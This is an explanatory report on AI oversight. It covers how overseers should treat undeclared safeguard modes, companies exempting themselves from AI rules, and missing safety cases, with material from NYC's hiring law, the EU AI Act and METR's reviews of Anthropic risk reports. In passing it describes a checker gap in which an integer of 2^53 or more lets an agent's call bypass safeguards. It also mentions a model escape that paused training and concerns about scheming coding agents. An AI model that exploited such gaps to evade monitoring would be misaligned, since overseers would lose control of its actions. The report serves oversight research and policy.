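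A company could also keep no log, leaving the overseer with nothing to count. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but according to Zhao, this requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Until then, an overseer that controls access to the restricted uses could require a log before granting it.

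### From declaration to finding

The overseer reads the declared mode, then tests it against what the deployment does. If the mode is missing, the overseer applies the default. The overseer also lets the company correct mistakes.

A standard form would make it easy to spot when an agent's declaration does not say whether it blocks or only observes. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file that accompanies each deployed agent and lists the actions the agent may take, must not take and must refer to a person. The file also specifies which events to log and how long to keep the records. An automatic validator rejects any file that lacks a required section.

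A Policy Card can forbid an action without specifying whether anything will stop the agent from taking it. None of the card's ten main sections is devoted to whether forbidden actions are blocked or only observed. An overseer could add a required field for this, and the validator would then reject any card that left it blank. The overseer would have to add the field to the official template, because the validator also rejects top-level fields that the template does not define.

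The field needs more than two possible values. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) distinguishes four ways in which a system may have controlled an action:

- The system could pause the action before it had any effect.
- The system received the evidence only after the action had run or the agent had aborted.
- Another system enforced the decision.
- The action ran under some control but without a firm check beforehand.

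A company should state separately for each role or tool whether the agent blocks or only observes, and what happens when the checker fails. The statement can still be short, such as "The agent blocks forbidden payments, observes document searches, and refuses all payments if the checker is down."

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats a claim about safeguards as false if a named control appears in the documents but not in the running configuration. An overseer can apply the same test by reading the mode from the live system. Oathpost does something similar internally, taking the mode from the company's stored rules and ignoring whatever mode the requesting software claims.

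The overseer can then have the agent attempt a harmless forbidden action, such as a one-cent payment to a test account, and see whether it goes through. It should repeat the test with the checker disconnected, because a deployment described as "enforcing" may let the action through in that case.

Testing should also include unusual inputs. Oathpost can check an action in four places: inside the agent's own program, at a gateway to its tools, on the network, or through a hook that a coding agent runs before each call. Shaw sent the same test cases through all four. In the 1,865 comparisons that were possible, the other three gave the same results as the check inside the agent's program. But when a call contained a whole number of 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) or more, the coding agent's hook never passed the call to the checker. Depending on the fail mode, the system either refused the call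 without recording a decision or did not stop it.

The handwritten test cases missed this defect, and Shaw found it only with automatically generated ones. A company could therefore declare "enforcing" in good faith and be mistaken, and an agent could get past its safeguards by writing one very large number.

If an AI agent does not say whether it blocks or only observes, the overseer should request this information and send a warning, as trade investigators do, and apply the default once the deadline has passed.

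*CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes a procedure in which an AI agent from one company audits research by an agent from another. Its principle that "absent evidence never counts in favour" is useful for this step. Under the procedure's rules, missing evidence is itself a finding, and work cannot move forward without a valid audit. Dong and Chen also warn about setups that publish verdicts but do not block anything. If the name of such a setup implies that it can refuse work, people will trust it more than its records justify. The same problem arises when customers think a deployment enforces rules but it only observes.

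The principle rules out a favourable default, but it does not by itself justify 20 findings. An undetermined result or a single finding for the missing declaration would also satisfy it. The case for all 20 depends on the comparison with the competitor that promised enforcement. There is also little evidence about how well the principle works in practice. CrossAudit ran in one author's chemistry project without a comparison group, and Dong and Chen do not claim that it was effective there.

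Under CrossAudit, someone can dispute a finding once. The auditor must then either withdraw the finding and log the reason, or uphold it. If the disagreement persists, a person decides. Changes to the rules take effect only between audit cycles.

An AI overseer could use both ideas. Suppose the company sees its 20 findings and then declares that its agent was only observing. If dated records, such as an old version of its Policy Card, show that this was true at the time, the overseer should withdraw the findings. But if the 20 actions were payments, the same records show that the company ran an observing agent where prevention was required, and the overseer can act on that instead. Without dated records, the declaration should count only from the day the company makes it, because otherwise every company could wait to see its findings before choosing a mode.

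### Does the rule invent a promise?

A company might object that it never promised to block anything, and that the overseer is punishing it for breaking a promise the overseer made up. But the company can remove the supposed promise with one truthful line saying that its agent only observes. This answers the objection if the company received a clear warning and had time to respond, but not for actions taken before the overseer announced the rule, because nobody could have avoided the consequences then.

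A company that admits it only observes may lose access to payments or other restricted uses. It would lose access because it cannot prevent forbidden actions, so a competitor that declared the same thing on the first day would lose access too.

A company that rents an agent and receives only the logs may not know whether the supplier's safeguards block anything. The overseer should accept "unknown" as an answer and treat the deployment as one that only observes. The company then avoids the 20 findings but cannot put the agent to the restricted uses until the supplier shows that the safeguards work.

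The objection is strongest when it concerns accuracy. "Enforcement failed 20 times" may be false, because the agent may only have been observing. The overseer should write what it knows: "20 forbidden actions carried out, mode undeclared, judged as enforcing."

The wording matters to anyone who later uses the register to study how well blocking works. Suppose the deployments declared as enforcing blocked 190 of 200 forbidden actions, or 95%. Adding the undeclared company's 30 out of 50 would lower the rate to 88%, even though its safeguards may not have been set to block the other 20. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* describes a similar problem with actions that a checker never evaluated. Counting them as compliant overstates an agent's reliability, and counting them as violations understates it. The overseer can apply the enforcement default when judging the company and still mark the deployment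 as undetermined in the data it gives to researchers.

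## Developers and users who decide for themselves that a rule does not apply

An overseer can judge an undeclared agent as enforcing only if it knows that the company owed a declaration. Many rules let the company decide whether it owes one. If the company decides that its system falls outside the definition, it files nothing, and nobody else learns that it made a decision.

*Self-exemption* is when a company decides for itself that a rule does not apply to it and so declares nothing. An outsider can't tell whether the company is exempt, has misread the rule or is evading it. A list of companies that should have declared would normally help, but here the list depends on judgements that each company makes in private.

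Some self-exemption is unavoidable, because no regulator can examine every piece of software in use, and the company usually knows best what its system does. The rules below differ mainly in whether the company has to tell anyone that it has exempted itself.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or a promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

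The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The city sets no minimum ratio. But under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 may be providing evidence to someone who wants to sue it.

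The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two employers buy the same hiring tool. The first gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and the candidate's experience 25%. The second gives the score 35% and the interview 40%. Only the first, which weights the score most heavily, has to commission an audit under New York City's AI bias audit law. A rejected candidate can't see the weights, and the second employer could have chosen its weights to avoid the law. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC’s AI Bias Audit Law* confirms that employers are outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

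### What 155 students could find

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested what an ordinary job seeker could learn under this law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, a random sample drawn mostly from firms that had hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about any audits or notices the search had missed.

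| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

It is tempting to read this as 5% compliance, but nobody knows how many of the 391 had to publish anything. If one in ten of the employers with openings in the city used a covered tool, about 27 of them owed an audit and roughly half had posted one. If half of them used a covered tool, about 134 owed an audit and only a tenth had posted one. (Even this assumes that everyone who posted an audit had to. One employer posted an audit together with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.)

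The researchers call this situation *null compliance*. They can count the employers that complied, but they can't call any of the others non-compliant, because an employer with no audit online might use no such tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool is out of scope. It might also be waiting for an auditor, withholding a bad result, or hosting the audit on a page that nobody can find.

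When asked, 23 of the 26 employers that replied said that the law did not apply to them. This was of limited help, because an employer could say so if it had no hiring software or if it had set the weights so that the law did not cover its software. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city.

There are signs, though not proof, that some employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market would fall below that level. Several also said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the students began, although it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

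Staying silent was probably also cheaper for an employer with a bad audit. The penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost much more.

### The city checked the employers that had declared

Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office later examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, DLA Piper reports.

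How the department chose the 32 employers matters more for a default rule. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it took them from lists of companies with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made. It therefore checked only employers that had already declared. Those employers now have at least 17 potential breaches recorded against them in total, while employers that published nothing have none, the same result as for the two developers at the start.

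The department otherwise waited for complaints. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a perfect hotline would not have solved the problem, because a candidate who never received a notice has no particular reason to suspect that a tool was used.

The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Given where it had looked, it was assuming compliance by default. It agreed to ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part but, citing limited resources, declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to research why complaints were so rare. Sources also disagree about its powers. Timko and Schmidt write that the law allows proactive enforcement, whereas *Null Compliance* holds that the law gives the department no power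 to investigate on its own initiative.

### How a provider exempts a system in the EU

The EU AI Act also relies on self-assessment, but a provider that exempts itself has to leave a record. The Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those intended for uses listed in its Annex III. The list covers eight areas, among them employment, education, policing and border control. A provider whose system is on the list can still exempt it, under conditions set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and duties in the European Commission's *Article 6*:

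1. The provider compares the system's intended purpose with the uses in Annex III. If none matches, the system is not high-risk under this part of the Act, and the provider can stop here.
2. If one matches, the provider checks whether the system profiles people. A listed system that does so is always high-risk.
3. If it does not, the provider may conclude that the system poses no significant risk. It must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or does a preparatory task.
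4. The provider writes down its assessment before it puts the system on the market or into service.
5. It registers itself and the system in a public EU database.
6. If a national authority asks for the assessment, the provider hands it over.

Using software to convert job applications into a standard format might qualify as a narrow procedural task, but using it to rank the applicants almost certainly would not.

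The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close the gap that New York left open. Under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not by itself exempt a system from high-risk classification, because the reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose. A provider also cannot split a hiring system into harmless-looking parts and exempt each one. If the parts together influence a decision about a person, the provider has to assess them as one system, even if they are agents that act in linked steps. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* adds that the four conditions for exemption are exhaustive and that providers must read them narrowly.

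Under the Act, the Commission should have issued these guidelines by 2 February 2026. It published the draft on 19 May.

The remaining gap is in step 1, where the provider itself defines the system's intended purpose. A provider that defines it so that nothing in Annex III matches never reaches the steps that require a record. The database will therefore show which providers admit that their system is listed in Annex III and claim an exception, but not which providers believe theirs isn't listed, some of which will be wrong.

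AI agents widen this gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A company that sells an agent for general office work may conclude that hiring is not one of the agent's intended purposes, and a customer may then use it to reject job applicants. The customer can take on the provider's duties by changing the purpose, but a customer that doesn't know this part of the Act won't register anything.

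### What the 2026 amendments changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that would have abolished the requirement to register exempted systems. The Parliament and the Council kept the requirement in their provisional agreement of May 2026, and the amended law entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) shortens the form a provider must complete. It deletes point 7, a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, and point 9, the list of member states where the system is available. The provider must still identify itself and the system, describe the intended purpose, state the system's status and name the condition it relies on.

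An entry will therefore disclose that a provider considers its system "preparatory" but not why, so a journalist or a rejected applicant can't judge the claim. An authority in Portugal can't tell from the entry whether the system is on sale there, which it would want to know before spending time on the system. The authority can ask for the full assessment, but nobody else has a right to it under this provision.

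The amendment saves providers very little work, because they must still write the full assessment and a short summary would have taken perhaps an hour more. The stated aim was to make registration "more proportionate", and dropping point 9 probably helps a small company that sells online and would otherwise have to keep updating a list of countries. Dropping point 7 is harder to defend, because outsiders need the provider's reasons to spot a bad exemption.

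Even the shortened form is a big improvement on New York's law because it gives authorities a list of everyone who has claimed the exemption. They can draw a random sample from that list and ask for the assessments. New York's department had no such list for hiring tools and ended up checking companies that had not tried to hide.

The classification rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. High-risk systems on the market by then are exempt from most of the duties until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For some years, a system could therefore also be missing from the database because it was on the market before the rules applied.

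The penalty for not registering an exemption is uncertain. The Act's own list of breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover covers the duties of high-risk providers, and does not name this one. National law will presumably decide the penalty in most cases. (A provider that misclassifies a system in order to avoid the high-risk rules can be fined under the Act, but an authority first has to find the system and then establish the motive.)

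The amendments give the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both. With some exceptions, the office supervises these systems itself and can fine their providers for breaching any applicable provision, including those missing from the list. If a company refuses a formal order to supply information, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover, that is up to €5 million a day.

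### Models above the compute threshold

The Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will.

A provider that believes its model is harmless despite its size must still notify the Commission under Article 52. It can attach arguments that the model is an exception, which the Commission then accepts or rejects. By contrast, the provider of a listed hiring tool can exempt itself without anyone's agreement, and the exemption stands unless an authority challenges it.

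A training-compute threshold is harder to reinterpret than an exemption based on purpose, such as one for "preparatory" tasks, a term lawyers can dispute in good faith. Engineers should get similar figures for the same training run. The weakness is that the developer holds the figures needed to check whether it has crossed the threshold. The threshold is also a crude measure of risk, since a developer may reach the same capabilities with less computing a year later.

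The Commission can address both weaknesses by designating models itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can designate a model above the threshold that nobody reported to it, or one below the threshold that has similar capabilities or impact. The criteria include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment no earlier than six months after the designation.

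The Commission can designate a model even if the provider isn't honest about it, but it has to notice the model first. It will notice one with millions of users but may miss one that a company uses only internally.

### Governments that list their own systems

Public bodies face the same question when they have to list the AI they use. Their lists are incomplete, even though they have fewer commercial secrets to protect.

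American federal agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses. Under a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, a use is presumed "high-impact" if it serves a listed purpose, such as deciding who receives a benefit. An agency can decide that a particular use is not high-impact, but it must document the decision. The presumption makes some self-exemptions easy to spot. If an inventory describes a tool for screening benefit claims but does not mark it as high-impact, a reader can ask the agency why.

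A presumption about listed uses doesn't apply to a use that the agency left out of its inventory. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 15 of 20 inventories had gaps or errors. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses, and agencies had marked 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety under the rules of the time. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish inventories, so the total leaves out some of the government's most consequential systems.

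Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies are meant to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. The standard became mandatory for central government departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records by January 2025. Departments decide which of their tools have a "significant" influence, so, as in New York, a department without a record may have no such tools or may have judged its tools insignificant. It may also be late, and the small total suggests that many were.

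New York City has an inventory under a different law, Local Law 35, and relies on its agencies to report their tools (City & State, 2026). A city spokesman said the March 2026 edition listed a record number. Without an independent count, nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from new tools and how much from agencies reporting old ones they had left out. The city could get a partial answer by comparing the inventory with its own software purchases.

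### Food ingredients that nobody announced

Since 1958, American food law has required a company to get FDA approval before it adds a new substance to food, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe. Congress meant this exception for ingredients like vinegar and salt. But for decades the law has let companies decide for themselves that an ingredient qualifies, without telling the FDA.

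The FDA runs a voluntary scheme in which companies can submit their reasons for judging an ingredient safe. In a 2013 study, Neltner and colleagues examined 451 of these notices, submitted from 1997 to 2012. In every case, the people who had judged the ingredient safe were employees of the company, employees of a consultant it had hired, or members of a panel that the company or consultant had selected. The study covered only companies that had chosen to submit their reasoning. A company can also withdraw its notice when the FDA raises questions, and rely on its own judgement instead.

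Nobody has a full count of the ingredients that companies never mentioned. In 2014 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, searched trade publications and company documents and found 275 ingredients that 56 companies appeared to be selling based on undisclosed safety decisions. As with the missing training-data summaries, this count includes only what one determined search found, and the true number may be much higher.

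In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a lentil product from the company Daily Harvest, and more than 130 went to hospital. The suspected cause was tara flour, an ingredient made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA looked for evidence that the flour was safe to eat and concluded in 2024 that it did not meet the standard for the exemption. By then the product had been off the market for two years. The agency first examined the exemption because people got sick, which is how unannounced exemptions usually come to light.

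In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore ending companies' right to exempt themselves without notifying the agency. Later that year the FDA put a proposal to make notices compulsory on its regulatory agenda. Companies keep the right unless such a rule becomes final.

Given this long history, AI regulators should require notices from the beginning, which is much easier than adding the requirement later. Once thousands of products are on the market because their sellers privately decided that a rule did not apply, a regulator that starts asking for notices may get more than it can read, and every existing seller has a reason to oppose the change.

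### Three remedies and their cost to small firms

The examples suggest three ways to make self-exemption visible.

| Remedy | Example | What a blank means afterwards | Cost to a small firm that is exempt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register the exemption | Listed systems in the EU | The firm thinks the rule never reached it, or it failed to register | A written assessment and a short form | Misses firms that define themselves out at the first step |
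| Presume coverage | EU models above 10^25 operations | The firm is covered until it shows otherwise | A reasoned case that may need expert help, unless the trigger excludes small firms | Sweeps in many harmless systems if the trigger is broad |
| Let the authority designate | EU models that nobody notified | Nothing, until the authority acts | None until the authority writes to it | Depends on the authority's staff and knowledge |

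Suppose 1,000 small firms sell software that a rule might cover, and 800 of them are in fact exempt. If registering an exemption takes one day, the exempt firms spend 800 days in total, compared with 8,000 if they must rebut a presumption and each rebuttal takes ten days. Designation requires nothing of them at first, but an authority that can examine 50 firms a year would need 20 years to examine all 1,000.

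These figures are invented, and one day is optimistic for the EU's version, because the written assessment takes longer than the form. But the order is probably right for any broad category of software. Registration is a small burden for each exempt firm and gives the authority a list to sample from, so it suits hiring tools and most other ordinary systems.

A presumption places little burden on small firms if they rarely do what triggers it. Hardly any small firm can afford a training run of 10^25 operations, so the EU's presumption for large models places almost no burden on them. But if the same presumption applied to every employer with hiring software, it would be a heavy burden on a company with 12 employees and a tool that schedules interviews.

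Designation works best as a backup to the other two, for firms that should have come forward and didn't. But it leaves small firms unsure whether the rule covers them until the authority acts. The authority can reduce that uncertainty by answering questions about coverage in advance and publishing the answers.

The EU also makes it easier for smaller companies to admit that a system is covered. Under the amended Act, small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, can use a simplified form for technical documentation and run a quality system in proportion to their size. Their maximum fine is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, so a company with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €150,000 for most breaches, rather than €15 million. The lighter paperwork gives a small provider less reason to stretch an exemption. The lower fine slightly weakens the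 deterrent against doing so, but a fine of €15 million would bankrupt a company of that size, and few authorities would impose it.

New York City could get much of the benefit by requiring every employer above a certain size to post a one-sentence statement, such as "We use software to schedule interviews but not to score candidates" or "We score candidates with software, but the interview counts for more." An employer could write this in a few minutes. The 373 employers without an audit in the Cornell sample would then have made claims that applicants could question and the city could check.

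## Missing safety cases

Showing that a powerful AI model is safe takes more explanation than showing that a rule does not cover a hiring tool, which may take only one sentence. An overseer can ask for a safety case for the model. If none arrives, the overseer has to decide whether the model may run anyway.

### What goes into a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives that define "safe enough", arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds. A shop that lets an AI agent issue refunds might write a very short one:

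- Claim: wrong refunds by the agent will cost the shop no more than £10,000 a month.
- Argument: the payment system refuses any refund that would take the day's total above £300. Even if every refund is wrong, the agent can lose at most £9,300 in a 31-day month.
- Evidence: the payment system's settings, and a test in which it refused all 2,000 refunds that exceeded the limit.
- Scope: the current payment system, with the limit switched on and no other way for the agent to spend money.

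A folder of test results would not be a safety case, because the reader would have to work out why the results mean that the agent is safe.

Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, and a developer with no safety case has not met it. If the overseer instead had to prove that the agent was dangerous, it would need settings and test results that only the shop has. The overseer would usually fail without them, and the agent would keep running.

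When the developer fails to meet its burden, the overseer can record "not shown to be safe", which is a weaker statement than "unsafe". METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. But it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests. In METR's view, an overseer that took the inadequate case as proof of danger would have been wrong.

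### Four ways a safety case can be missing

A developer that hasn't submitted a safety case may never have written one. It may still have done all the relevant tests, so the overseer should ask for the test results while it waits for the safety case.

A safety case can also go out of date. If the shop raises its daily limit to £400, the agent can lose £12,400 in a month, but the old document still looks complete. An example case by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model and for a limited amount of extra training, after which the developer must write a new case. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers its models as of 15 July, before the company released Claude Opus 5. OpenAI plans to reassess its reports on models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. An overseer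 can make outdated cases easy to spot by requiring each one to include the model version and an expiry date.

A safety case may leave out a hazard. The shop's, for example, covers refunds but not the chance that the agent emails one customer's address to another. Such a gap is hard to notice because the overseer has a finished document and must think of the missing hazard independently. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case, which would put the AI system "on trial". Whoever writes the risk case would have a reason to look for hazards that the developer missed.

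A developer may have written a safety case but withheld it. An overseer that cannot see the case should treat it as unwritten, since otherwise any developer could claim to have an excellent one without showing it. Withholding part of a safety case from the public is easier to justify, because the details might help attackers or competitors.

### Offshore oil and gas: no accepted case, no operation

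On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, started a pump whose safety valve another crew had removed for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen concluded that the night shift did not know the valve was missing. The paperwork about it had not reached them, and they in effect applied a favourable default to the missing document by assuming the pump was usable.

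Cullen's 1990 report recommended requiring operators to demonstrate to a regulator that their installations were safe, and regulations followed in 1992. By November 1993 operators had submitted a safety case for every installation, and by November 1995 the Health and Safety Executive had accepted them all.

An operator still may not run an installation in British waters without an accepted safety case. For a new production platform, it normally sends the case to the regulator at least six months before operations begin. The case must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and explain how the operator controls them. The regulator's specialists ask questions and then accept or reject the case. Acceptance means they are satisfied with the operator's approach, but the operator remains responsible for safety. It must run the installation as the case describes, get a revised case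 accepted before making a major change, and review the whole case at least every five years.

No British installation has had a comparable disaster since, but this is weak evidence that the rule works. If such a disaster happened on average once every 25 years, the chance of none in the 31 years since November 1995 would be about 29%. Other things changed after Piper Alpha. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety away from the department that promoted oil production, and operators had to fit emergency valves to pipelines. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners consider them effective.

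Critics argue that safety cases can turn into paperwork. The engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that people arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports their argument. Between 2004 and 2007, the offshore regulator inspected nearly 100 installations and found poor maintenance of safety-critical equipment on many of them, even though their safety cases had been accepted.

In the best-known failure, a British Nimrod military patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that 40% of the hazards in it were still "open" and 30% were "unclassified". Many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. A reviewer could have discovered the problem by counting how many of the listed hazards had a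 finished assessment.

### The 2024 proposals for frontier AI

Clymer and colleagues proposed a procedure for writing AI safety cases. The developer defines the whole system and the decision it wants to make, lists the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies its assumptions about where the system will run. It then divides the system into parts and assesses the risks from each part alone and from interactions between them.

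They describe four kinds of argument that a developer could use:

- *Inability*: the system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. For example, testers train it to do simplified versions of dangerous tasks, and it still fails.
- *Control*: the system might be capable of causing a catastrophe, but measures such as monitoring and isolation would stop it.
- *Trustworthiness*: the system could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
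- *Deference*: AI advisers that have themselves proved credible judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as AI became more powerful. They also recommended that auditors keep checking accepted cases and revoke certification if new evidence undermines a case.

Buhl and colleagues focused more on how companies and governments could use safety cases. A company could use one to decide whether to release a model, and a regulator could use one to check compliance with the law. They warned that the methods were immature, that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, and that regulators would need enough staff to review the cases.

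Companies have since adopted parts of these proposals, but none of the main laws in the EU, California and New York requires developers to get a regulator's approval for a safety case before releasing a model.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI had a partial halting rule before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 bars deployment of a model with "High" capabilities until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and for "Critical" capabilities it also requires safeguards during development. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after a model escaped.

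In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how the company handles models in research, internal use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

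The company has also built a central system, Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if researchers have not written a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room becomes unavailable, frontier models in research also stop. Oathpost, by contrast, lets an agent's action through by default when the checker does not respond.

OpenAI still produces the evidence, reviews it and decides whether it is good enough. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the process. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often a model has failed a review or whether a deadline has influenced one.

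Anthropic has published a more detailed argument in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), whose contents list sets out eight claims about the danger that its models might pursue aims of their own. One is that severe hidden misalignment of this kind, across many situations, is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments in deliberately training bad ones, an analysis of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. Another is that its list of threats is sufficient, which gives reviewers something specific to dispute if they think of a hazard it left out.

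*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticism by the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's latest safety policy drops its commitment to slow down or stop, even if competitors do not, when it cannot make a good enough safety case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That flexibility makes the default for Anthropic's own missing safety cases favourable to the company, or at best undetermined.

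### How METR treated evidence the public could not see

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the eight claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

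The conclusion rested mostly on what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, the claim that a model is not capable of causing a catastrophe. That argument gets weaker as models improve, so the conclusion could go out of date quickly.

Jurkovic and colleagues had Anthropic's internal version of the report, including examples withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version who assumed that the missing passages made no difference would therefore have been too optimistic.

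Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR disclosed both the right and the absence of redactions. If no review had appeared, outsiders could not have known whether METR had written one. An overseer that accepts such a veto should at least insist on being able to announce when a company uses it.

METR had better terms for its next assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could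 and could not discuss.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

This is a good way to treat withheld evidence because the evaluator judges the full version and the public can see where it has to take the evaluator's word. But a table of gaps cannot show whether METR interpreted the withheld evidence correctly, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

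METR also found that Anthropic's February report had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR thought the survey was too small to be strong evidence anyway, but the same mistake lets a developer that reports nothing top a league table.

### When the supplier's case does not cover the customer's use

A developer's safety case is unlikely to cover everything its customers do. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through this problem in a role-playing trial in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write some of the robots' software. The danger was that the agent might be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims.

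Google DeepMind had published an argument about this danger that could serve as a "component" safety case. RobotCorp could start from it but still needed a case for its own robots. While developing that case, the researchers withdrew an inherited justification for human oversight. They also examined the delay between detecting a problem and responding, the chance that the agent would become more capable while the case was in force, and the code already in robots RobotCorp had shipped. Switching off a misbehaving agent does not fix faulty code in a customer's factory.

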